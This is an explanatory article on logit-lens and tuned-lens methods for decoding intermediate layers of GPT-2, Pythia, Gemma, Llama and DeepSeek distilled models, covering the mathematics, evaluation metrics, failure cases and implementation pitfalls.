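# Reading the intermediate layers of GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek distilled models with lens methods

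## What a lens does, and the models it has been applied to

A lens is a method for reading a language model partway through its computation. GPT-type language models take in text and return the probability that each entry in a fixed vocabulary comes next. They compute these probabilities through a series of layers, six in the smallest Pythia model and 126 in the largest Llama 3.1, and each layer passes on long lists of numbers that people can't interpret directly. A lens converts one of those lists into a ranking of vocabulary entries.

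The first lens method appeared in nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020). Nostalgebraist applied the output stage of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, to the model's middle layers and got recognisable words. Researchers have since altered the method in several ways and applied it to other families of open models: Pythia (EleutherAI), Gemma (Google DeepMind), Llama (Meta) and DeepSeek's distilled models. The distilled models are Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the answers of its own stronger model, R1.

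### From tokens to a prediction

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments, and gives each one its number in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. The model then looks each token up in its embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. In the largest GPT-2 a row is a vector of 1,600 numbers. That length is the model's width, and it stays the same from the first layer to the last. (GPT-2 also adds a vector that marks the token's position in the text.)

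From this point the model keeps one vector for each token position, and this running vector is the residual stream. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it. If hₖ is the vector on entry to layer k, and Fₖ is everything that layer computes, then

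hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + Fₖ(hₖ)

After the last layer, the final normalisation rescales the vector, and the unembedding matrix turns the result into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The matrix has a row for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the rescaled vector (the matching entries multiplied together and added up). The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that they add up to one.

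For example, in a toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of three words, the vector might be (2, 1) and the rows might be (1, 0) for "cat", (0.5, 0.5) for "dog" and (−1, 1) for "the". The scores are then 2, 1.5 and −1, and the softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03.

Without the normalisation step, a lens would give badly wrong results. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so the vector tends to get longer with depth. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports average vector lengths for a Gemma model with 46 layers: about 940 at the first layer, 3,300 at layer 12, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the last. The length drops by about 4,100 between layers 42 and 43, but the last vector is still about 46 times as long as the first. If the toy vector above were 46 times shorter, its three probabilities would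 be 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, which are so nearly equal that they would hardly amount to a prediction. Normalisation removes the difference in length, so the result depends mostly on the vector's direction.

Two kinds of normalisation are in use. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then multiply each entry by a factor learned in training. The final normalisation's factors suit last-layer vectors, because it was applied only to those during training.

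### Reading a state before the last layer

Every layer's vector has the same width, so the output stage will accept any of them. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write out what this involves. With U for the unembedding matrix, the model's real scores, seen from layer k, are

scores = U · Norm[ hₖ + Fₖ(hₖ) + Fₖ₊₁(hₖ₊₁) + … ]

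where the sum runs over all the layers still to come. The logit lens, which is nostalgebraist's original method, sets those updates to zero and computes U · Norm[hₖ]. The result is the answer the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing. On some models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo among them, that answer is mostly useless, and the other lenses exist largely for this reason.

A lens outputs a prediction of the next token rather than a description of the current one. In "The capital of France is", the vector at "is" starts as the embedding of "is" and must end up giving "Paris" a high score. Applying a lens at that position in each layer tracks this change.

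One reason to read the intermediate layers is to find where in the network an answer forms. *interpreting GPT* gives the example of a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice. At the second occurrence GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the word ranks far down until the very last layers. Someone who saw only the output would expect copying a repeated phrase to be easy and to happen in the early layers.

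The middle layers of a network can also hold a more accurate prediction than its output. Belrose and colleagues gave models a few worked examples with wrong answers, followed by a new question. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, predictions read from an early layer were more accurate than those from the final layer, which were no better than guessing. The later layers had moved the prediction away from the right answer, a change that can't be seen from the output alone.

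Researchers could already examine intermediate states with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property, such as a word's part of speech, in a layer's vectors. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) point out in *Lenses*, a teaching text on these methods, that a probe needs a separate classifier for each layer and a set of labels chosen in advance, and that its results may not reflect how the model does the task it was built for. The logit lens needs neither labels nor training, because it decodes the vectors with the model's own prediction step. However, a lens can only express what a vector holds as scores for next tokens. As nostalgebraist noted from the start, a vector may well carry other information that no list of tokens will reveal.

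### Measuring how good a readout is

Suppose a model with a three-word vocabulary gives final probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at some position, and a lens at an earlier layer gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

KL divergence measures how far the lens's distribution q is from the model's own distribution p. The formula is KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log₂(p(v)/q(v)), summed over every vocabulary token v, and the result is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the example it is 0.12 bits, while a lens that swapped the first and last probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) would score 1.68. KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense because it depends on the order of its arguments. In the example, KL(q‖p) is 0.13 bits.

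Belrose and colleagues averaged each distribution over a large body of text and took the KL divergence between the averages. The logit lens on GPT-Neo 2.7B was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's output at most layers. The outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ in size by a factor of 75, were only 0.0068 bits apart. Averaging hides disagreements that cancel out, so the divergence at individual positions is usually larger.

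Perplexity compares a distribution with the actual text rather than with the model's own output. The surprise at each position, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability given to the actual next token, and perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise. If a lens gives the true tokens at two positions probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the surprises are 1 and 3 bits, the average is 2, and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a uniform guess among four tokens. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, measured a perplexity of 35.1 for the smallest GPT-2 and 8.6 for the largest. A lens can reproduce a weak model's output exactly, with a KL divergence of zero, and still have a high perplexity.

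Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which the lens and the model rank the same token first. The three-word example counts as full agreement, even though the lens gives the top word a probability of 0.5 and the model gives it 0.7.

The rank of a token is its place in the lens's ordering. If the model's final answer is "Paris" and two other tokens score higher at layer 20, then "Paris" has rank 3 there. Rank can show that an answer is close to the top before it gets there, which top-1 agreement does not. The meaning of a rank depends on vocabulary size. Rank 100 is in the top 0.2% of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and in the top 0.04% of Gemma 4's 262,000.

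Comparing models of different depths requires two more quantities. Relative depth is a layer's index divided by the number of layers, so layer 12 is at 1.0 in the smallest GPT-2 and at 0.25 in the largest. Prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the top token stays the same. If the top token in a 12-layer model is "the" through layer 8 and "Paris" from layer 9 onward, the prediction depth at that position is 9.

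### The five families

Models within a family mostly share their vocabulary, normalisation and training data.

| Family | Vocabulary | Normalisation | Input and output matrices | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | LayerNorm before each part of a layer | one tied matrix | WebText: about 8 million web documents linked from Reddit |
| Pythia | about 50,000 | LayerNorm before | separate | the Pile, a mostly English collection; 300 billion tokens |
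| Gemma 2, 3, 4 | 256,000 to 262,000 | RMSNorm before and after | one tied matrix | web text, code and mathematics; for Gemma 4 also images and audio, in over 140 languages |
| Llama 3.x | 128,256 | RMSNorm before | separate; tied in the 1B and 3B models | mostly public web text and code |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | as the base model (about 152,000 for Qwen) | RMSNorm before | separate from 7B upward | the base model's data, then R1's answers |

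When normalisation comes before each part of a layer, that part works on a rescaled copy of the residual stream and adds its update to the original. Gemma also rescales the update before adding it. Pythia runs the attention and feed-forward parts in parallel on the same vector, rather than in sequence as usual, so each layer makes a single combined addition.

Depth and width differ from size to size.

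| Model | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | 12 | 768 |
| GPT-2 medium (355M) | 24 | 1,024 |
| GPT-2 large (774M) | 36 | 1,280 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 48 | 1,600 |
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 512 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 768 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 1,024 |
| Pythia 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5,120 |
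| Gemma 2 2B / 9B / 27B | 26 / 42 / 46 | 2,304 / 3,584 / 4,608 |
| Gemma 3 1B / 4B / 12B / 27B | 26 / 34 / 48 / 62 | 1,152 / 2,560 / 3,840 / 5,376 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 35 | about 1,500 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42 | about 2,600 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | about 3,800 |
| Gemma 4 26B (mixture of experts) | 30 | about 2,800 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60 | about 5,400 |
| Llama 3.2 1B / 3B | 16 / 28 | 2,048 / 3,072 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 |
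| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 70B | 80 | 8,192 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 1,536 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 3,584 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, from Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, from Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5,120 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, from Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 5,120 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 80 | 8,192 |

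The GPT-2 dimensions come from Radford and colleagues, whose original parameter counts (117M, 345M, 762M and 1,542M) OpenAI later corrected. The Pythia rows follow *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). Gemma 4's layer counts come from Google DeepMind's model card. Its widths are estimates, calculated by dividing the embedding parameters in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) by the vocabulary size. The same counts suggest that Gemma 4, like its predecessors, uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. In the 31B model, 1.41 billion embedding parameters and 29.29 billion others add up to the full 30.7 billion, which leaves none for a second matrix. The remaining rows are the standard dimensions of the released models.

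Two features of Gemma 4 matter when applying a lens to it. The E2B and E4B models give every layer its own small embedding of each token, so information about the input enters at every layer, not only at the start. Google DeepMind also added a scaling factor to each layer to keep the numbers within the range of a 16-bit format, so the growth in vector length measured on the 46-layer Gemma may not carry over to Gemma 4.

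A larger model does not always have more layers. Pythia 1.0B has 16 layers and Pythia 410M has 24, because the larger model's extra parameters are in its width. In Gemma 4, the 26B model has 30 layers, while E2B, the smallest model of that generation, has 35. The 26B model is a mixture of experts, with only 3.8 billion parameters active for any one token. A statement that something happens "later in larger models" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether "larger" means more parameters or more layers.

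Pythia is the best of the five families for separating the effects of depth and width. The 1.0B and 1.4B models have the same width but differ in depth (16 and 24 layers) and number of attention heads. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers, but the 1.4B model is twice as wide. Biderman and colleagues trained every size on the same text in the same order, so differences between the readouts of two such models do not come from the data. In GPT-2, each step up in size adds both 12 layers and extra width, so no two sizes share a depth or a width.

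The DeepSeek distilled models have the same architecture as the models they started from, but different weights. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek distilled R1, which has 671 billion parameters, into smaller existing Qwen and Llama models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B has the same number of layers (32) and the same width as Llama 3.1 8B, so a researcher can compare layer 20 of one with layer 20 of the other and attribute any difference to the further training.

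Distilled models of different sizes are harder to compare because they don't all share the same base model and tokenizer. Laber and colleagues name this as a possible confound in their own results. It affects lenses directly, because a Llama-based and a Qwen-based model rank different lists of tokens and may split the same word differently. Comparisons among the Qwen-based models are closer. The 1.5B and 7B versions both have 28 layers and differ in width, while the 14B and 32B versions have the same width, with 48 and 64 layers.

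## Why the logit lens works on GPT-2 and fails on some other models

The logit lens computes U · Norm[hₖ]. The model's scores are U · Norm[hₖ + Rₖ], where Rₖ is the sum of the updates from layer k and every later layer. The lens therefore sets Rₖ to zero, and its top token matches the model's only when adding Rₖ would not change which token comes first.

Whether it does depends on how Rₖ changes the relative scores of the competing tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes RMSNorm as Norm(z) = Γz / r(z), where Γ holds the learned factor for each coordinate and r(z) is the root mean square of the vector. Since r(z) is the same for all tokens, it affects their probabilities but not their ranking. If u_A and u_B are the rows of the unembedding matrix for tokens A and B, the model ranks A above B when (u_A − u_B) · Γ(hₖ + Rₖ) is positive, and the lens does so when (u_A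 − u_B) · Γhₖ is positive. If the lens ranks A above B, later layers can add a large Rₖ without changing that order, as long as Rₖ doesn't favour B by more than the lens's margin for A.

Belrose and colleagues replaced each of Pythia 6.9B's 32 layers in turn with a layer that adds nothing. Only removing the first layer did serious damage, and perplexity barely rose for the others. But a lens in the middle of that model removes 16 layers at once, which is a much harsher intervention.

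### What nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the lens on the largest GPT-2, using part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract as the text. Many of the early guesses were wrong but sensible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the readout was first "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it was first "million", then a comma. The abstract continues with "billion", so here the readouts ended at GPT-2's own wrong prediction.

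The lens output usually went from nonsense in the earliest layers, to words of the right part of speech or register, to better guesses, although some of these phases were missing at some positions. By the middle layers, the model's final top token usually already ranked near the top.

The readout after the first layer was already closer to the final output than to the input token, whereas nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from one to the other across the layers. Readers of the post pointed out that KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so nostalgebraist also measured divergence from the input. The jump after the first layer was still there but smaller, and the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or low thousands, out of 50,257. "Plasma", a word that GPT-2 would later have to copy, was preserved especially well, and nostalgebraist guessed that the early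 layers preserve rare tokens so that they can be copied later. Nostalgebraist acknowledged that "G" and "PT" were not preserved as well on their first appearance in the abstract, which counts against this guess.

It isn't obvious that the trick should work at all. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and compute exactly the same outputs, while its intermediate states would make no sense to the output stage. Nostalgebraist offered two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so leaving a coordinate alone is the easiest thing for it to learn. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. (If the penalty on a change of size 4 is 16, four changes of size 1 cost only 4 in total.)

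Each layer adds to a running vector, which explains why a network can be readable with the logit lens. But this doesn't predict which networks will be readable, because the models on which the lens fails are built the same way.

A later comparison supports the view that GPT-2's states are unusually close to the form the output stage decodes. The Jacobian lens multiplies hₖ by a matrix computed from the model's later layers before decoding it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the logit lens as the special case in which that matrix is the identity, so a concept must already lie along its output direction for the lens to detect it. If GPT-2's states were badly misaligned, the Jacobian lens should do better on them. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers compared on GPT-2 small and at 22 of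 23 on GPT-2 medium, where the exception was a rank of 220 against 221. This is a single forum post on two small models, but the result held after the Jacobian lens was refitted on more data.

### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on models of up to 2.7 billion parameters and found that it extracted little of use from GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's open replication of GPT-3. The proposed remedy was an extended form that keeps the last layer:

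LogitLensExt(hₖ) = U · Norm[hₖ + F_L(hₖ)]

Here F_L is the last layer's update, computed directly from hₖ, skipping the layers in between. This should help if the last layer makes a large adjustment that the output stage relies on. However, the last layer learned to work on the output of the layer just before it, and a state from layer 5 may look nothing like that. Keeping the last layer solved only part of the problem. In an example from Belrose and colleagues for GPT-Neo 2.7B, a 32-layer model, nothing interpretable appears before layer 21 even with the last layer kept.

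The extended form also complicates comparisons between model families. Belrose and colleagues kept the last layer when they evaluated lenses on GPT-Neo but left it out for GPT-2, Pythia and OPT (Meta's 2022 family of open models), so they did not produce all the perplexity curves the same way. They tested BLOOM 560M, the small version of a multilingual open model, with and without the last layer, and the logit lens had much higher perplexity than the tuned lens each time.

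The lens fails differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half the layers, its top token is often the input token. At the last word of "The capital of France is", for example, the lens would return "is" with high probability for much of the network. A reader who didn't know about this problem might conclude that the model is predicting a repeated word.

Elsewhere, the logit lens's early layers are dominated by tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent, according to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), which sorted top-ranked tokens by how common they are. It attributes this to the final normalisation and unembedding matrix being unable to decode those layers. It also notes that the rare group is by far the largest. In a vocabulary of GPT-2's size, that group contains 98% of the entries, so picking tokens at random would produce nearly the same pattern.

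The logit lens fails to different degrees on different models. Belrose and colleagues found that it was usable on Pythia but clearly worse than a trained lens, and that its results varied more between Pythia sizes than the trained lens's did.

### Later layers that add a constant

Setting Rₖ to zero would be reasonable if later layers added nothing on average. If their average contribution is far from zero, the model can learn to depend on it as a fixed offset, which the lens omits.

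In a toy model with two tokens, a width of two and no normalisation, token A has the scoring vector (1, 0) and token B has (0, 1). The state at some middle layer is (1, 2), so the lens gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2, and predicts B. The later layers add (3, 0) on average, and exactly that in this case, so the final state is (4, 2) and the model predicts A. Adding (3, 0) to the middle state before decoding makes the lens predict A too, without running the later layers.

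The second row below adds another position, with a state of (0, 4), where the later layers add the same offset.

| Middle state | Lens: P(A), P(B) | Final state | Model: P(A), P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.27, 0.73 | (4, 2) | 0.88, 0.12 |
| (0, 4) | 0.02, 0.98 | (3, 4) | 0.27, 0.73 |
| average | 0.14, 0.86 | | 0.57, 0.43 |

At the second position the lens has the right top token but still errs in the same direction, giving B too much probability. Belrose and colleagues call this kind of consistent error bias and measure it as the KL divergence between the lens's average distribution and the model's. In the table the bias is 0.72 bits, and adding (3, 0) reduces it to zero.

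The gap of 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B is a bias of this kind, and some of it remains until the end of the network. Since each bit is a factor of two, the lens's average probability for the tokens that the model tends to favour is typically too low by a factor of 16 to 32.

Belrose and colleagues argue that a bias like this undermines a popular interpretation of the readouts, in which a model starts with a guess and revises it as evidence comes in. A rational person can't predict which way new evidence will move their beliefs, because they would already have adjusted for anything they could predict. But on GPT-Neo, anyone who knows the bias can predict the direction of the later changes before seeing the text. So if a common word's probability rises steadily through the layers, that may only mean that the lens gave it too low a probability in the early ones.

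Low bias alone does not make a lens accurate. A lens that ignored the text and returned the model's average distribution at every position would have zero bias. An offset has the same limitation because it corrects only the average. If the later layers added (0.5, 0) at the first position in the table, the model's answer would be B, but the corrected lens would give A.

### Outlier dimensions and drifting covariance

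An offset can't help when the states change shape with depth. Part of that change comes from outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest. RMSNorm divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries, which the largest ones dominate. In (2, 1, −1, −2), the first entry becomes 1.26, but if the last entry were 100, the first would become 0.04. An outlier can also determine how tokens rank. With a weight of 0.1, that coordinate adds 10 to a token's score before rescaling, while the other three entries together could add at most 4 with weights of 1 or −1.

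These outliers cause no problems at the model's last layer, where training has fitted the unembedding matrix to the ones normally present. But outliers differ between layers. For example, Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two of them. A lens that depends on a coordinate being large or small may therefore do badly at some layers for reasons that have little to do with what the model has computed by then.

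After excluding the two outliers, Belrose and colleagues still found a gradual change across the layers of Pythia 12B. They computed each layer's covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together, and compared the matrices using a measure that ignores overall size. Neighbouring layers were similar, and the similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew. The final layer often differed sharply from the ones before it, which is particularly bad for the logit lens because it decodes every layer as if it were the final one.

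The two-token model shows why an offset alone can't always correct drift. Suppose a middle layer keeps its evidence for A in the second coordinate and its evidence for B in the first, and later layers swap them. The state (1, 2) then leads to the answer A, and (2, 1) leads to B. The logit lens gets both wrong. An offset that corrects (1, 2) must raise A's score relative to B's by more than 1, and one that corrects (2, 1) must lower it by more than 1, so no single offset does both. A matrix that swaps the coordinates corrects both, which is why the tuned lens learns a matrix as well as an offset for each layer.

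The general assumption is that intermediate states and the output vocabulary share one space, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They consider this assumption safer for the residual stream than for the separate outputs of attention and feed-forward parts, and doubtful in models that rotate their representations from layer to layer.

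### Tied embeddings

A model with tied embeddings uses the same row of numbers to represent a token as input and to score it as a possible output. In the earlier toy model with the words "cat", "dog" and "the", the row for "the" is (−1, 1). If the matrices are tied, a position holding "the" starts out as (−1, 1), which gives scores of −1 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and 2 for "the". The lens therefore returns the input token until the layers have added enough to outweigh the embedding.

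In models with separate input and output matrices, a token's embedding usually contributes almost nothing to that token's own score, because its input and output vectors are nearly perpendicular. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, measured an average cosine similarity of −0.001 between each token's input and output vectors in Pythia 2.8B. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports the same near-right angles in several other models with separate matrices.

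BLOOM and OPT-125M have tied embedding and unembedding matrices, which is consistent with the logit lens repeating their input tokens. Belrose and colleagues, who reported those readouts, did not offer this explanation. Tying alone is not enough, because GPT-2's matrices are also tied and its early layers "almost never look like the input". Tying makes the repetition possible, but whether it lasts presumably depends on what the first few layers do with the embedding, and GPT-2's first layer replaces most of it.

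Tying the embedding and unembedding matrices may also make early layers harder to read, even though the input embeddings are then the same vectors the model uses to produce its output. Lopardo and colleagues trained a tuned lens on each of two OLMo-1B models from the Allen Institute for AI, one tied and one with separate matrices. At the input layer, the readout was about 9.2 bits from the final output in the tied model and about 7.0 bits in the untied one. The gap narrowed gradually with depth.

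The proposed explanation is that, early in training, the shared matrix receives much larger gradients from its scoring role than from its input role, so it becomes a good output matrix and a mediocre input one. After a fitted linear alignment, the tied OLMo matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output matrix and 0.53 with its input matrix. Scaling up the input-side gradients during training reduced the imbalance, which is better evidence than the comparison alone. The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of the data, so we can't be certain that tying caused the 2.2-bit gap. The same pattern appeared when comparing GPT-Neo with Pythia and in two sizes of Qwen3.

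### Applying the lens to Pythia, Llama and Gemma

The formula stays the same from family to family, but "Norm" and "hₖ" refer to different things in the code. Llama and Gemma use RMSNorm, while GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm. Without their learned factors, LayerNorm turns (1, 2) into (−1, 1) and RMSNorm turns it into (0.63, 1.26). With the scoring vectors of the two-token model, B's probability is 0.88 after LayerNorm and 0.65 after RMSNorm. Published versions of the lens also differ in how they normalise. Nostalgebraist's original plots normalised the vectors but left out the learned factors, and the formula in Zhang and colleagues' survey has no normalisation. Leaving out the learned factors can change even the ranking.

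In GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, researchers can also decode the residual stream midway through a layer, after attention has added its update and before the feed-forward part has. Pythia runs the two parts in parallel, so it has no such midpoint, and code that reads one has to treat Pythia as a special case.

Of these models, Gemma differs most from GPT-2. It multiplies each embedding by the square root of the model's width, a factor of 48 in Gemma 2 2B, while the unembedding step uses the same rows unscaled. The final normalisation cancels this factor when the lens decodes the embedding alone, but combining an unscaled row with later updates makes the input token's share 48 times too small. Gemma's extra normalisation also rescales the outputs of attention and the feed-forward part, so a researcher who wants to decode either contribution alone must capture it after that step. The Gemma 2 code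 stores each RMSNorm factor as its difference from one, so a hand-written version of the normalisation must add the one back.

Gemma 2 also caps its final scores by replacing each score s with 30 · tanh(s/30), which Gemma 3 does not do. The cap never changes the order of tokens, but it compresses the gaps between them. Scores of 30 and 20 become about 22.8 and 17.5, and the odds between the two tokens fall from about 22,000 to 1 to about 215 to 1. Omitting the cap from a lens therefore doesn't affect top-1 agreement, but it makes the KL divergence wrong.

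Llama 3's tokenizer can reduce logit lens readouts to unreadable fragments because it splits characters in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, into bytes. For this reason, *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) uses the older Llama-2-13B to illustrate what the logit lens shows as a model moves a word from one script to another. When Llama-2-13B rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, pieces of the word in Latin letters ("ka", "adu", "va") appeared in layers 20 to 40 before the Devanagari did. For its counts on Llama 3.1 and other models, the paper uses only the last ten layers, where readable Latin-letter forms had appeared.

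Other differences come purely from software. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, a library that gives researchers one interface to many models, notes that the standard Hugging Face code uses different names for GPT-2's layers and Llama's. Version 4.54 of that code caused a bigger problem. Llama and Qwen layers had returned a tuple whose first item was the state, and now they returned the state itself. Old code that took the first item still ran, but it now got the state for only the first text in the batch. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

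A quick test at the last layer catches most of these mistakes, because the lens skips nothing there and must reproduce the model's output exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes running this check on every prompt, with the final normalisation applied once. The Hugging Face code normalises the last state before returning it, so a loop that treats all layers alike will normalise it twice. The test doesn't show whether the earlier readouts are meaningful. GPT-Neo, for example, passes it even though the logit lens works poorly on its earlier layers.

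### LogitLens4LLMs on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

By 2025 much of the available lens code still covered only GPT-2 and early Llama models. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) extended coverage to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the generation behind several of the DeepSeek distilled models. It uses the usual lens formula with the model's own final normalisation. It adds hooks, pieces of code that copy a model's internal values as it runs, at four points in each layer: after attention, at the halfway vector, at the feed-forward output and at the end of the layer. The toolkit decodes these values and draws heatmaps of the top tokens by layer, for one prompt or many.

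Wang's printed equation for a layer adds the attention and feed-forward outputs but leaves out the incoming vector, which Llama and Qwen layers carry forward. The model code is therefore a better guide for anyone writing their own version.

The paper does not measure how well the lens works on the new models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whether by KL divergence, perplexity or top-1 agreement. It also gives no figure for the "small overhead" that Wang claims for the hooks. Its only example is the prompt "The capital of France is" on Llama-2-7B, an older model. Wang interprets the heatmap as showing that layers 5 to 15 establish the meaning and layers 20 to 30 settle the exact word, which is plausible for this one prompt.

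## Trained lenses and their cost as models grow

The tuned lens learns the correction that the logit lens lacks. For each layer k it has a translator, made up of a matrix Aₖ and an offset bₖ, and it computes

TunedLens(hₖ) = U · Norm[Aₖhₖ + bₖ]

The final normalisation and U come from the model and stay frozen during training, like the rest of the model. If Aₖ is the identity matrix and bₖ is zero, the formula is the logit lens, and Belrose and colleagues start training from that point. The documentation of their software library, *Tuned Lens*, from EleutherAI and the research organisation FAR, describes a translator as a replacement for all the remaining layers. The library trains a translator because states may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched" from one layer to the next.

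Learning a separate unembedding matrix for every layer would require more parameters than learning translators. In Pythia 12B, which has a width of 5,120 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix would have about 256 million parameters, compared with 26 million for a translator. Belrose and colleagues also found that new unembedding matrices needed more training steps and larger batches, and often ended up with worse perplexity.

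### Training on the model's own predictions

Training uses the text only as input. At each position, the full model produces its final distribution p, the lens produces a distribution q from layer k, and training adjusts the translator to lower the average KL(p‖q). If the model wrongly gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 after "The capital of Australia is", the lens is trained to give it 0.6 too. Belrose and colleagues chose this target because a probe trained on correct answers can learn to compute things that the model itself never computes.

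"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" trained its lenses for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or roughly 65 million tokens in total, and evaluated them on another 16.4 million. Where possible, it used text held out from the model's own training data. For GPT-2 and BLOOM, whose developers had not released any, it used held-out text from the Pile. Training the translators for a whole model took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

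The loss also determines what an ideal lens would output when a state isn't enough to predict the model's final output. Suppose the same layer 3 state occurs in two equally common texts, but later layers bring in different information from earlier positions, so the model gives token A a final probability of 0.9 in one text and 0.1 in the other. A lens applied to that state alone must give the same output for both texts, and the mean, 0.5, has the lowest average KL divergence. An early tuned lens readout is therefore a forecast of the model's final output, averaged over the ways the rest of the computation might go. A real translator can only approximate this average, because a matrix and an offset can't express every function of the state.

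### Why the translator needs a matrix

The swap of coordinates from the previous section shows what training an offset alone can and can't achieve. In the two-token model without normalisation, the first coordinate is A's score and the second is B's. Suppose that two middle states, (1, 4) and (4, 1), are equally common, and that the later layers swap the coordinates, turning each state into the other.

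| Middle state | Final state | Model: P(A) | Logit lens: P(A) | With offset (4, 0): P(A) | With swap matrix: P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | (4, 1) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| (4, 1) | (1, 4) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.05 |

The logit lens gives high probability to the wrong token at both positions, with a KL divergence of 3.9 bits at each. Adding (4, 0) gives the right top token for the first state but makes the second readout worse, and the average divergence rises to 4.8 bits. As before, no single offset can get both right. Because the two errors mirror each other, the KL loss is lowest when the offset leaves the gap between the scores unchanged, which has the same effect as no correction.

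The bias is still zero because the lens and the model both give A an average probability of 0.5 over the two positions.

A matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps the coordinates back and reproduces the model exactly, but other matrices do equally well. With rows (−1, 1) and (0, 0), the scores become 3 and 0 for the first state and −3 and 0 for the second, which give the same probabilities as the model's. The loss depends only on the output probabilities, so two translators with very different matrices can be equally good lenses.

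### The 2023 results

Belrose and colleagues plotted the perplexity of the logit lens and the tuned lens at each layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter EleutherAI model with the same architecture and training data. The tuned lens had lower perplexity throughout. It also varied less from one model to another, which matters when comparing models of different sizes. If the logit lens gives different curves for Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 2.8B, the cause may be the coordinates each model happened to learn in training rather than its size.

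The tuned lens also had lower perplexity than the logit lens on the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models. Belrose and colleagues left out the 350M OPT model because it normalises after each part of a layer, and both lenses assume that normalisation comes before. In the GPT-Neo 2.7B example where the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, the tuned lens gave plausible words. On the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, the tuned lens for Pythia 12B became very confident in early layers once the model had processed "It was the best of times", which suggests that the model had memorised some of the passage.

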